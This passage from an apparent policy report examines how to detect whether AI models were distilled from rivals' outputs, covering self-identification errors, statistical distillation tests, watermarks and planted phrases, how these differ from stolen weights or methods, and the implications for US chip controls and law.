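Many of the disputed models have public weights, and almost anyone can query the rest, so an outsider could look for the teacher's influence in the student without relying on the accuser's records of who sent which prompts. The weakest evidence of this kind is a model that gives the wrong name for itself. The strongest comes from secret marks that a provider puts into its answers before anyone trains on them.

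### A model that gives the wrong name

Within days of V3's release in December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* reproduces a 27 December post by Lucas Beyer, who got that answer in five of eight attempts. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from a quarter to nine-tenths. Willison writes in *DeepSeek v3* that he asked "what model are you?" and got the answer that it was based on GPT-4. When he asked "what deepseek model are you?", the answer was correct, but the question already included the name DeepSeek.

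A language model has no built-in record of who made it. Training it to predict the next word pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. If nine in ten of the AI assistants in that data answer "What model are you?" with "I am ChatGPT", a model with no other guidance will give that answer about nine times in ten. Many copied ChatGPT conversations appeared on the web after 2022, while a new model's name rarely appears in text written before the model existed. Danshyna (2024), in *A new Chinese AI model calls itself ChatGPT. Here's why it's happening*, relays a similar explanation from TechCrunch. Developers normally correct the name with extra examples in fine-tuning, or with a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before each conversation. Where the correction is weak, the model gives the more common name.

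The OpenAI-written pages in DeepSeek's web data are therefore enough to explain V3's mistake, though deliberate distillation would produce the same one.

Models also commonly name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found this in 11 of 41 models (26.8%). Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, and some named more than one. The models that named OpenAI came from StepFun, which the US agencies accuse of distillation, and from the Allen Institute for AI, which openly trains on synthetic data and which nobody accuses of a covert campaign. A model from the French company Mistral named Anthropic. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which looks invented. *STEMMA* (2026), a separate test published in August, likewise found that most models with the wrong identity named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

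The wording of the question matters too. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini typically agreed when researchers asked whether it was Claude. GPT-4o corrected them when they used the wrong name, but a supposedly identical version reached through the API gave confused answers. Nobody concludes from this that OpenAI and Google distilled Claude. A model may also give links or documentation that belong to another company's service. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes this mistake to general training data that mentions popular services, which is also an innocent explanation.

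If half of all models distilled from OpenAI's called themselves ChatGPT and a tenth of other models did (both figures are invented), a model's use of the name would multiply the odds that it was distilled from OpenAI's by five. In the earlier example about provider logs, leaked details of a senior employee multiplied the odds of distillation by 300. A model giving its own correct name is even weaker evidence about distillation, because any developer can train a model to do that.

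### Measuring resemblance

A student might also write like its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) measured this by comparing a teacher with a student before and after the student was fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. Distillation brought the student's answers closer in meaning to the teacher's, for both Qwen and Llama models. Trained classifiers were also less able to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, though some differences remained.

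Distillation makes a model more like its teacher, but an investigator rarely has a copy of the suspect model from before the alleged distillation, and models can resemble each other for other reasons. They may have trained on the same web pages, or the questions may be so easy that every competent model gives nearly the same answer. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) addresses these problems for models that read images as well as text. Its test checks whether the alleged teacher assigns high probabilities to the suspect's answers, then compares the result with other reference models to allow for shared data and easy tasks.

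Prompting a suspected model to reproduce its teacher's answers is an unreliable test. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey et al., 2026) points out that models often fail to reproduce text they trained on, and sometimes produce passages they never saw. It adds that most methods for deciding whether a particular text was in a large model's pre-training data do little better than chance. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that proving distillation is a somewhat different problem, because the investigator wants to know whether a model trained on another model's writing in general, not on one particular passage.

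### Distillation inference

*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), a three-page preliminary study, treats the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the suspect model independently. The test estimates how often an independently trained model would look at least as much like a student of the teacher as the suspect does. That frequency is the p-value, and a small one is evidence against independent training.

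Nobody knows in advance how independent models behave on a given set of questions, so Chen and Du trained shadow models, stand-ins whose training the auditor controls. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every suspect and shadow model started from Llama-3.2-3B. Each shadow model trained on a random half of the auditor's 500 questions. Fifty learned the teacher's chain of thought, and another fifty learned only the reference answers.

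The auditor then gives each model the teacher's reasoning one token at a time and records the probability it assigned to each token before seeing it. The average of the logarithms is the model's score on that question. A model that learned from the teacher should find the teacher's wording less surprising. For question $i$, the evidence against a model with score $g_i$ is

$$\lambda_i = \log \frac{p(g_i \mid \text{distilled shadows})}{p(g_i \mid \text{independent shadows})}$$

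with a bell curve fitted to each group of shadow scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distilled shadows average −0.50 on a question and the independent ones −0.56, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. A suspect that scores −0.52 gets $\lambda_i = 0.06$, which raises the odds of distillation by only 6%. In the study's real data, a test that used one question at a time, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of independent models, caught only 8.6% of distilled ones.

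Adding up the questions changes this. Five hundred questions at 0.06 each give a total of 30, and the odds would rise by a factor of about ten trillion if the questions were independent. They aren't, because a model that happens to write like the teacher will do so on most questions. Chen and Du therefore rank the suspect's total against the totals of the $M$ independent shadow models:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{M + 1}$$

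where $k$ is the number of independent shadow models that score at least as high as the suspect. With 50 of them and $k = 0$, $p$ is 1/51, or just under 0.02, and it cannot go lower.

At that level the test caught every distilled suspect and flagged none of the independent ones. It did equally well when the auditor used only the words each model would have chosen, not their probabilities. When the suspect had trained on a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning, its score fell, but the test still flagged it at the 0.05 level.

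### Why a real case is harder

The result is encouraging, but almost everything about the set-up favoured the auditor. All 500 questions came from the pool on which the suspects trained. A provider could reproduce these conditions only if its logs showed which prompts the suspect's developer had sent, so the test still depends on the logs. It would help little if a laboratory bought transcripts or used accounts that the provider never detected.

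The suspects and shadow models also shared a base model and a training procedure. To test Kimi K3 in the same way, an auditor would need the version of K3 that existed before the alleged distillation, and Moonshot has no reason to hand it over. Fine-tuning a hundred copies of a model with 3 billion parameters is cheap, but it is expensive with 750 billion, the size of GLM-5.4's base model. Fifty shadow models are also too few to certify a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms among 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, and certifying a rate of 0.1% would take 999 independent shadow models.

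The choice of innocent models matters most. The independent shadow models learned from reference answers and never saw any model's reasoning, but a real developer that never used Claude may well have trained on reasoning from R1, Qwen or another open model. Chen and Du did not test any suspect that had learned from a third model, so their test may partly detect training on machine-written reasoning in general. The accused would raise this objection in a real dispute.

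### Marks planted beforehand

A provider can make copying easier to detect by watermarking its text. In the simplest watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" of, say, half the vocabulary, so the list changes as the text goes on. The provider's software slightly favours green words, so marked text should contain noticeably more of them than the roughly 50% expected in ordinary text. A student model trained on marked text inherits a weaker preference for the same words, an effect researchers call radioactivity.

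Xu and colleagues give a cautious formula for the p-value. If a fraction $g$ of the student's next words is green over $n$ different contexts, and chance would give a fraction $\gamma$,

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If a student picks green words 52% of the time, the test gives $p = 0.45$ after 1,000 contexts, which is no evidence of a watermark, and $p = 0.0003$ after 10,000. The test can therefore detect a faint inherited mark, but only with a lot of text.

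A stronger mark is easier to find but makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues try to make the mark easier to detect for the same loss of quality with antidistillation fingerprinting, which concentrates the nudge on words the student is likely to learn. A small proxy model stands in for the unknown student. If the proxy gives word $t$ probability $q_t$, and it gives the green words total probability $L$, the nudge is $q_t(1 - L)$ for a green word and $-q_t L$ for any other.

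In the coffee sentence at the start of the report, if the student's column is the proxy and "mug" and "thermos" are both green, the ordinary watermark boosts both words equally. The new method boosts "mug" by 0.14 and "thermos" by only 0.02, because the student already gives "mug" a high probability and will absorb that preference more easily.

The researchers tested this with 100 students trained on marked text and 100 trained on unmarked text. In the most realistic setting, where the proxy was a different model from the student and the auditor saw only text, the method caught 55% of the marked students without flagging any of the unmarked ones, compared with 24% for the ordinary green list. But at that strength the teacher solved only about 67% of a set of school mathematics problems, against around 80% at a gentler setting. Few providers would give paying customers a model weakened that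 much. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to suspicious requests. A student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and the signal weakens as the marked share falls.

Other watermarks avoid this drawback by leaving the teacher's overall probabilities unchanged and using the key only to choose among the likely words. *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic now marks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The exchanges that Anthropic counted in its September report all date from July or earlier, so this mark can't settle those accusations, though it could matter for later ones.

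Chang and colleagues also propose a more sensitive way to find an inherited mark from text alone. They feed the suspect's answers to a small, clean model and compute what change to its weights would make those answers more likely. They do the same with text that the teacher wrote under its real key and under 999 decoy keys, then remove the changes that unmarked models also produce. If the suspect's change is closest in direction to the change for the real key, that key ranks first out of 1,000 and the p-value is 0.001.

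The researchers trained 1,200 student models, with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters, on watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older test, which counts favoured words, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics.

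The test needs questions that resemble the student's training data. Among students trained on competition-style mathematics, it caught 96% at the 0.1% level with similar problems, 3% with school mathematics problems and none with coding or chat questions. It also needs a lot of marked text in the training set. With the harder three-token watermark and a 1% false-alarm rate, it did no better than chance when up to 10% of the examples carried the mark, and caught over 90% of students once three-quarters did. A laboratory that mixes Claude's outputs with those of several other teachers could easily have too little marked text to detect, even without trying to hide anything.

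### A planted phrase

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that plants an arbitrary fact in the teacher's output instead of a statistical bias. A second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning, keeping the logic and the answer, and inserts a meaningless equation such as "x137 = 666" into 10% of the examples. The auditor later gives the suspect model the first half of the equation and checks whether it completes the second.

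With 20 queries per trial, the researchers detected the phrase in 99% to 100% of trials, depending on the student, and the false-alarm rate was 0% to 2%. With five queries, detection dropped to 55% on Llama-3.2-3B but stayed at 98% or above on the other two students. The teacher's accuracy rose slightly, from 88.8% to 91.0%, because the rewriting model corrected some mistakes. Paraphrasing the marked text before training made the phrase easier to detect.

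The false-alarm figures come from repeated trials on three kinds of student, so they are weak evidence of how hundreds of unrelated models would respond. Another problem is that honest customers also receive the planted phrase, and if they post it online, a later developer's web crawler can pick it up.

| Method | What the provider needs | Students tested | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
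| Distillation inference (Chen and Du) | The prompts the suspect trained on | One 3-billion-parameter base model | 100% | None among 50 models; the test certifies 2% |
| Watermark, newer test (Chang and colleagues) | A watermark in place beforehand | 24 models, up to 8.2 billion parameters | 79% or 45%, depending on the watermark | 0.1% |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues) | A mark that lowers the quality of answers | 3-billion-parameter models | 55% | None among 100 models |
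| Planted phrase (Ma and colleagues) | Rewritten reasoning | Three models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | 99–100% with 20 queries | 0–2% |

### What further training does to a mark

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned from a teacher's text, so Chang and colleagues continued to train their marked students on unmarked data. After more supervised fine-tuning on reasoning about code and science, the text-based test caught only 3% of students at a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, which is no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on mathematics questions in several languages, it caught 33%. These figures are for the watermark that was easiest to detect.

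The mark was still in the weights, however. An older test, which requires the weights and the marked text the students trained on, caught 92% and 99% of the same two groups. A provider that kept the answers it sold could run this stronger test on a model with public weights, such as Kimi K3. With a closed model, it would have only the faded signal to test.

After reinforcement learning, the mark was still detectable at the 5% threshold in every student. But the researchers ran only a small amount of it, on groups of 10 to 20 students. In one mathematics run, the weights moved only about a hundredth as far as they had in fine-tuning on reasoning. Thinking Machines ran far more reinforcement learning when it trained Inkling, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the mark would survive training on that scale. Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the planted phrase survives later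 training.

### How a good test accuses the wrong models

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 published models for one company's mark, and that 20 of them trained on its text and the other 980 did not. The table applies Chang and colleagues' detection rates for the easier watermark. It also includes Chen and Du's test, assuming it works equally well on all 1,000 models.

| Test | False-alarm rate | Guilty models flagged, of 20 | Innocent models flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
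|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Distillation inference | 2% | 20 | 20 | 51% |
| Watermark | 1% | 17 | 10 | 64% |
| Watermark | 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 94% |

The second row is the most likely to mislead. Its test catches every guilty model and clears 98% of innocent ones, but about half of its accusations would be wrong because there are so many more innocent models. Even the strictest test becomes less reliable if the regulator screens for ten companies' marks at once, because that means almost 10,000 comparisons and about ten false alarms, against the same 16 correct results.

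The advertised false-alarm rate may also be too low for a particular provider, because Chang and colleagues' rate holds on average over randomly chosen keys, while a provider uses its own key. Across 129 combinations of clean models and settings, the typical key produced 4.3% false alarms at the 5% threshold, and the worst produced 23%. Some of that spread is chance, since the worst of 1,000 well-behaved keys could reach about 13%. A provider with an unlucky key could still accuse far more innocent developers than it expects, so it should first test the key on models with a known history.

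The sums look much better when there is already a reason to suspect one developer. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

If a provider's logs had already made the odds of distillation even, a positive result from a test with 100% detection and 2% false alarms would raise them to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. In the screening example, the odds started at 1 to 49, and the same result raised them only to about even. A positive result is therefore much more useful for checking a specific accusation than for finding suspects.

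### What a positive result proves

A watermark gives the clearest result because its secret key could hardly have influenced the suspect model except through the teacher's text. If the test finds the real key in the suspect's answers, and the false-alarm rate is low enough, the suspect almost certainly trained on the teacher's text. Because detection is specific to the subject, a positive result in mathematics also suggests examining the mathematical part of the training data.

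The mark doesn't identify who collected the text. The developer could have used false accounts, bought transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, or crawled pages where customers had posted their conversations. The text could also have come through an intermediate model if the mark can survive two rounds of distillation. None of these studies tested that. The mark is the same whether the first customer followed or broke the provider's terms.

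Detecting a watermark also does not measure how much the teacher's text helped the student. At the 0.1% level, Chang and colleagues detected the watermark in 56% of the students built on Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small model that Meta made for filtering unsafe content. Those students solved only 3.8% of the school mathematics problems after distillation.

A negative result proves even less. Dilution and later fine-tuning can hide a mark, and grading and data cleaning leave almost nothing to find. A laboratory that used Claude only for grading and data cleaning could pass every test described here, even if that work used a great deal of Anthropic's computing power.

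## Telling distillation apart from stolen weights and stolen methods

Most investigations begin when a model looks better than its developer's chips should allow, and there is no watermark to test for. Distillation is one explanation, but the developer could also have stolen a rival's weights or training methods. CNAS lists industrial espionage and distillation as separate ways China tries to overcome its shortage of computing power.

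OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have accused others of using their models' outputs for distillation, but none has alleged that a rival holds its weights. US politicians still often speak of "model theft", which blurs differences that matter when judging such claims.

### What the taker gets

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, a copy takes up about 670 gigabytes and fits on nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, and a thief would need none of them. But the owner goes on to release better models, and the thief can keep up only by training the stolen one further or stealing again.

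Stolen weights leave from storage that only a few employees should be able to reach, while the answers used for distillation go out through the service that the company sells. The size of the transfer doesn't distinguish the two. At about four bytes per token, the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax would fill 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, roughly as much as V3's weights or somewhat more.

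A training method is knowledge, such as how to design a model, how to mix its data, or which settings keep a large run stable. An intruder can find it in code and internal documents, and an employee who changes jobs can remember it. Whoever takes a method must still train a model, but gets more from the same compute in every later run. If a stolen technique halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer doing a run the size of V3's pre-training would avoid using another $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. On a run ten times as large, it would avoid $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP without taking anything more.

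That advantage shrinks as competitors discover the same technique or read about it. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told the House committee on China that DeepSeek had developed a way to reduce the computing and memory that attention requires, and that other Chinese laboratories such as Z.ai had adopted it. Z.ai got the method from a rival without stealing it, so finding the same method in two companies' models is poor evidence of theft.

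Distillation transfers the skills that the developer asks about. The student model must start out good enough to learn from the answers, and the developer still needs its own chips, especially for reinforcement learning. The student keeps what it learned if the provider closes the developer's accounts, but the developer needs new outputs from the teacher model to pick up its next skill.

Student models can also outperform their teachers, as some did in Apple's experiments. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that lead to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus.

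| Question | Stolen weights | Stolen methods | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the taker get? | The whole model | Knowledge of how to train better models | Text that demonstrates chosen skills, or grades and cleaned data |
| How does the taker reach it? | A break-in or an insider | A break-in, an insider or a new recruit | Accounts with the provider, resellers, or bought conversation logs |
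| What must the taker still spend? | Chips to run the model | A full training programme | A base model, training on the outputs, and usually reinforcement learning |
| How much ability transfers? | All of it, at the date of the theft | None directly | Large gains in some skills and little or none in others |
| How long does the benefit last? | Until newer models overtake the copy | Through every later run, until the method becomes common | The skill stays, but new skills need new outputs |
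| What traces remain? | Near-identical answers and probabilities, a matching design, intrusion records | Intrusion or employment records, similar code, often nothing in the model | Provider's logs, and sometimes an inherited watermark or style |

These kinds of copying can overlap. A thief could use the stolen weights to train a student model, with access to every probability and all of the hidden reasoning. The student would resemble the stolen model, but the provider's logs would have no record of the copying. The same would be true of a student trained on bought transcripts, so a strong resemblance and empty logs don't prove that anyone stole the weights. A watermark could help tell the two cases apart, because a thief running the bare weights would normally produce unmarked text.

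### Checking that the developer really had few chips

An assessor should first check whether the model really performs better than its developer's compute would predict, by counting all the compute behind it and testing it on questions the developer could not have trained on. The likely reasons Chan lists for Chinese laboratories staying close behind American ones are more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation. Smuggled chips and computing power abroad both mean that the developer had more compute than outsiders thought.

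KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on a German AI site, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If that is right, anyone who judged K3 by the chips inside China undercounted the computing power used to develop it.

Rented compute also makes it harder to compare companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. These two companies also have the largest exchange totals in Anthropic's September report. If a study found that companies with more exchanges had better models, the difference might only reflect their access to chips.

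Sokhansanj (2026) makes the opposite comparison in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February report, yet its models are among China's strongest. He suggests that its distillation may therefore have been closer to ordinary industry practice. That reading was reasonable in July but is weaker now, because Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks to DeepSeek, and the February figure never included anything DeepSeek may have taken from OpenAI.

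### Is the surprise in the base model?

If the developer has published its base model, an assessor can compare it with other base models trained with a similar amount of compute. An unexpectedly good base model suggests better methods, better data, unreported chips or stolen weights.

Distillation is a less likely explanation at this stage. A developer can use a rival's model to clean its pre-training data or write some of it, but generating all of V3's pre-training text with a teacher model would have taken trillions of tokens, which the provider would probably have noticed. Smaller amounts can also get in innocently, through web pages that contain a chatbot's answers.

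If the base model is ordinary and the finished model is excellent, distillation becomes more plausible. But a developer can produce the same jump with its own reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek says it did with R1-Zero. DeepSeek published the weights of V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1, so outsiders can measure each step.

The best check is to rerun the developer's stated recipe on its published base model and compare the result with the released model. For R1, DeepSeek put the chip time at $294,000, which a government institute could afford several times over. The institute would have to collect its own training problems, because DeepSeek did not publish its data. A result close to R1 would show that DeepSeek didn't need o1's reasoning, though not that it never used any. A failure might only mean that the institute chose worse problems or missed a setting that DeepSeek left out of its paper.

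The kind of improvement also helps identify distillation, because fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning did little to improve specialist knowledge in the OpenThoughts experiment. If a finished model suddenly answers many more obscure factual questions correctly, the facts probably came from pre-training or from a search tool that testers left on.

Many developers publish only the finished model, so outsiders cannot do this check. A developer that wants to rebut an accusation could help its case by releasing the base model.

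### Does the improvement follow the queries?

A provider's logs show which skills an alleged distiller asked about, such as agentic coding in Anthropic's account of MiniMax. If training on the responses helped, the alleged distiller's next model should improve most in those skills.

Comparing two releases from the same company isn't enough, because the whole industry has been working on coding. The assessor should also look at a company that nobody accuses. If $\Delta_q$ is a company's gain in the heavily queried skill and $\Delta_o$ its average gain in other skills, the quantity of interest is

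$$\text{excess} = (\Delta_q - \Delta_o)_{\text{accused}} - (\Delta_q - \Delta_o)_{\text{comparison}}$$

In an invented example, the accused company's model gains 20 points in coding and 8 elsewhere, a difference of 12. The comparison company's model gains 16 in coding and 6 elsewhere, a difference of 10. The excess is only 2 points, so the evidence is weaker than the 12-point difference alone suggests. One tester should run all of the models, because a different set-up can shift a score by more than 2 points.

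A clean comparison company is hard to find. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk, testifying in his case against Sam Altman, acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. If the comparison company also distils, the excess will be too small.

The more serious problem is that companies query rival models about the skills they are already trying to improve. A lab that sends Claude millions of coding questions has probably also assigned its best engineers to coding, bought coding data and spent its reinforcement learning budget on it. Its model would then get better at coding even if Claude's answers had contributed nothing.

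A narrower pattern would be more convincing. If a developer asked Claude mainly about one obscure programming tool, and its next model was unusually good with that tool but not with similar ones, general investment in coding would be a poor explanation. The provider should record its prediction before the model comes out, since it's easy to find a suspicious match afterwards among hundreds of test results. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could have given an outside auditor a sealed list of the targeted skills. Nothing in its account suggests that it did.

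### What benchmark profiles can show

The most common argument that a model was distilled uses test scores instead of logs. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and coding than on tests of abstract reasoning, and some people see this as a sign of distillation. CNAS considers distillation a major threat but warns against this inference.

CNAS compares results on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in software, with results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Chinese models appear closer to American ones on the software test and further behind on the puzzles. CNAS says this pattern fits distillation, because technical skills may be easier to extract, but is "equally consistent" with Chinese developers putting their limited resources into economically useful technical skills. It concludes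 that nobody can distinguish the two explanations without the base model, the private training data and the distilled text.

If both explanations predict the pattern equally well, seeing it should not change the odds an assessor gives to distillation. Finding it in more Chinese models should not change those odds either, if the companies that made them all have the same commercial reasons to work on software.

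A third explanation is that developers train towards well-known tests. New questions of the same kind would reveal this, because a model that has only prepared for the test should do worse on them. But new questions would not distinguish distillation from a developer's choice to prioritise that skill, since both produce real ability.

### Does the gain survive a loss of access?

If a company loses access to a rival's model, its next releases should show whether it depended on distillation. A company that did would keep the skills it already had but improve more slowly in those it had been learning from the rival's model. A company with stolen weights or methods would carry on as before. Testing the old model again would not show the difference.

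The providers' 2026 safeguards came close to such a cut, but Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If Moonshot's next model is as good as expected, this could mean that Moonshot never needed distillation or that those models were adequate substitutes.

A slowdown can also have causes unrelated to distillation. The company may have attempted a bigger model, run short of money or lost staff. The most important alternative at the moment is the US rule of 19 November on overseas data centres, which took effect in the same season as the safeguards. Chan expects a loss of distillation to show first in intermediate releases, which helps to separate its effect from the rule's.

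The best test is therefore an intermediate release from a company that depends little on overseas chips. Triolo says that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Zhipu is an imperfect test because the chip rule may also delay its GLM-5.5. DeepSeek may be a better test if it has lost access to Claude and GPT, but nobody outside the companies can confirm whether it has.

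The checks are most useful together. For each one, the table shows what an assessor would suspect and what else could produce the same result.

| Finding | Suspicion it supports | Innocent explanation to rule out | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model is far better than its compute predicts | Stolen methods or weights | Published methods, better data, rented chips | Full chip records, design compared with the alleged victim's |
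| Large jump only after post-training | Distillation | The developer's own reinforcement learning | A rerun of the stated recipe |
| Gains concentrated in queried skills | Distillation | The developer prioritised those skills | A prediction recorded before release |
| Improvement slows after a cut in access | Distillation | Chip limits, a larger model, lack of money | An intermediate release unaffected by chip limits |
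| Model reproduces another's probabilities almost exactly | Stolen weights | A licence, or a shared open base model | Comparison of the weights themselves |

### Does distillation rescue the case for chip controls?

US export controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve an American lead in AI. When a Chinese laboratory produces a strong model with few chips, critics of the controls take this as evidence that the policy has failed. Anthropic argued in its February post that much of Chinese developers' progress comes from American models, and that people who cannot see the distillation wrongly conclude that these developers got around the controls through innovation. It added that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips, so restricting chips limits both direct training and distillation.

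The reply weakens the critics' evidence without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese model as strong as Kimi K3 had a 10% chance of appearing if the controls worked and nobody could distil, and a 60% chance if the controls failed. Seeing such a model would then cut the odds that the controls work to a sixth of what they were. If distillation raised the 10% to 40%, seeing the model would cut the odds only to two-thirds. Rapid progress would stop being evidence against the controls only if it were just as likely when they worked as when they failed. That would require distillation to make up for nearly all the missing compute, and Anthropic's logs can't show that it does.

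Whether chip controls are working also depends on their goal. Distillation might explain why controls that keep chips scarce have failed to keep Chinese models far behind. If so, an official who wants to limit the number of chips can call the controls a success, but one who wants to preserve the lead over Chinese models also has to deal with distillation.

Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone" and expects restricting it to be far harder than restricting shipments of physical goods. He thinks fully blocking it is almost impossible because customers can reach the models through so many distributed routes. The providers' safeguards seem to have slowed two developers in November, which is some evidence against his view. However, Moonshot reportedly moved to other teacher models, which supports it.

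Lambert and Anthropic nevertheless reach similar conclusions about chips. Lambert thinks that restricting GPU sales would have far more impact than restricting distillation, but he doesn't think distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training. If he is right, Anthropic has a weaker explanation for their progress, but the policy it recommends may still be sound.

Anthropic's claim that distillation needs advanced chips is true of some parts of the process. One training pass over 150 to 400 billion tokens, for a model of V3's size, would take only 1% to 3% of the FLOP used in V3's pre-training, so chip controls would hardly stop a developer from training on the distilled text. They would have a much larger effect on training the base model and on reinforcement learning. CNAS argues more carefully that chip controls limit the computing power available to turn distilled outputs into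 better models and to deploy them.

The trouble Chinese developers have had with chips is more direct evidence that the controls work. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, writes that DeepSeek released V4 significantly late because it first tried and failed to train the model on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's. He sees chip controls and measures against distillation as complementary, and criticises the April White House memo for leaving the controls out. Chan agrees that the controls have slowed China in the near term, but argues that they have also pushed it to build its own chip industry and may speed up that effort in the longer run.

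Supporters of the controls should say in advance what would change their minds. If they attribute all fast progress to distillation and all slow progress to the controls, no evidence could count against the controls. A fair test would be a near-frontier model from a developer that had independently verified chip use, rented little compute and did not distill from American models. Chan told VOA that the real benchmark will be models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Such models would settle the question about hardware, but an assessor would still have to check whether American models generated the training data.

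### What the law prohibits

Under US law, distillation is easier to challenge over how the developer got access to the rival model than over how it used the model's answers. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, a student commentary for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, finds that no existing legal tool was designed for distillation and that none is enough alone.

The most direct claim is breach of contract, since the main providers' terms forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. Tiwari points out that a developer that buys harvested outputs from a data broker, or sends its queries through an intermediary, may not have broken any contract with the provider. This could apply to SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from vendors.

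False accounts create a more serious risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the law to make liability depend on whether users entered parts of a system that were closed to them, not on their purpose. Sokhansanj concludes that an ordinary breach of terms generally does not violate the law, but he thinks a case is possible if a distiller returns through false accounts or other people's credentials after the provider has cut it off. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of people who used others' details to get past the login of a public state website.

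CNAS adds that fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud and that related payments could count as money laundering. Enforcing these laws can be difficult when the defendants are abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its AI models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

The provider probably doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A customer who contributed enough to the text may have a claim, but that wouldn't help the provider. If DeepSeek's crawler collected answers that ChatGPT users had posted online, OpenAI would have little basis for a copyright claim. Sokhansanj also rules out patent claims, because distillation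 doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

Distillation comes closest to theft under trade-secret law, and the two lawyers disagree about how close. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that using a bot to take more than anyone could feasibly collect by hand could be improper. Tiwari thinks courts could extend this reasoning to distillation, though imperfectly. Sokhansanj thinks the case is the outer limit of the argument and doesn't cover distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

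Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret than ordinary answers, because the provider tries to keep it from customers. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained complete private reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic had already alleged that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI has since made a similar charge against people associated with Moonshot. Both companies allege only attempts. A provider that could prove an attempt had succeeded would have a much stronger claim than one that could show only the number of exchanges.

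Stolen weights raise fewer of these difficulties. Tiwari says weights may qualify as trade secrets, and a thief who breaks into a company's systems to copy them clearly lacks permission. Secret training methods can also qualify, but competitors may still learn a method from a published paper or discover it independently.

### Bessent's line and the bill in Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew the government's clearest distinction between distillation and IP theft on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released K3. In a post quoted by The Straits Times, he said sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft".

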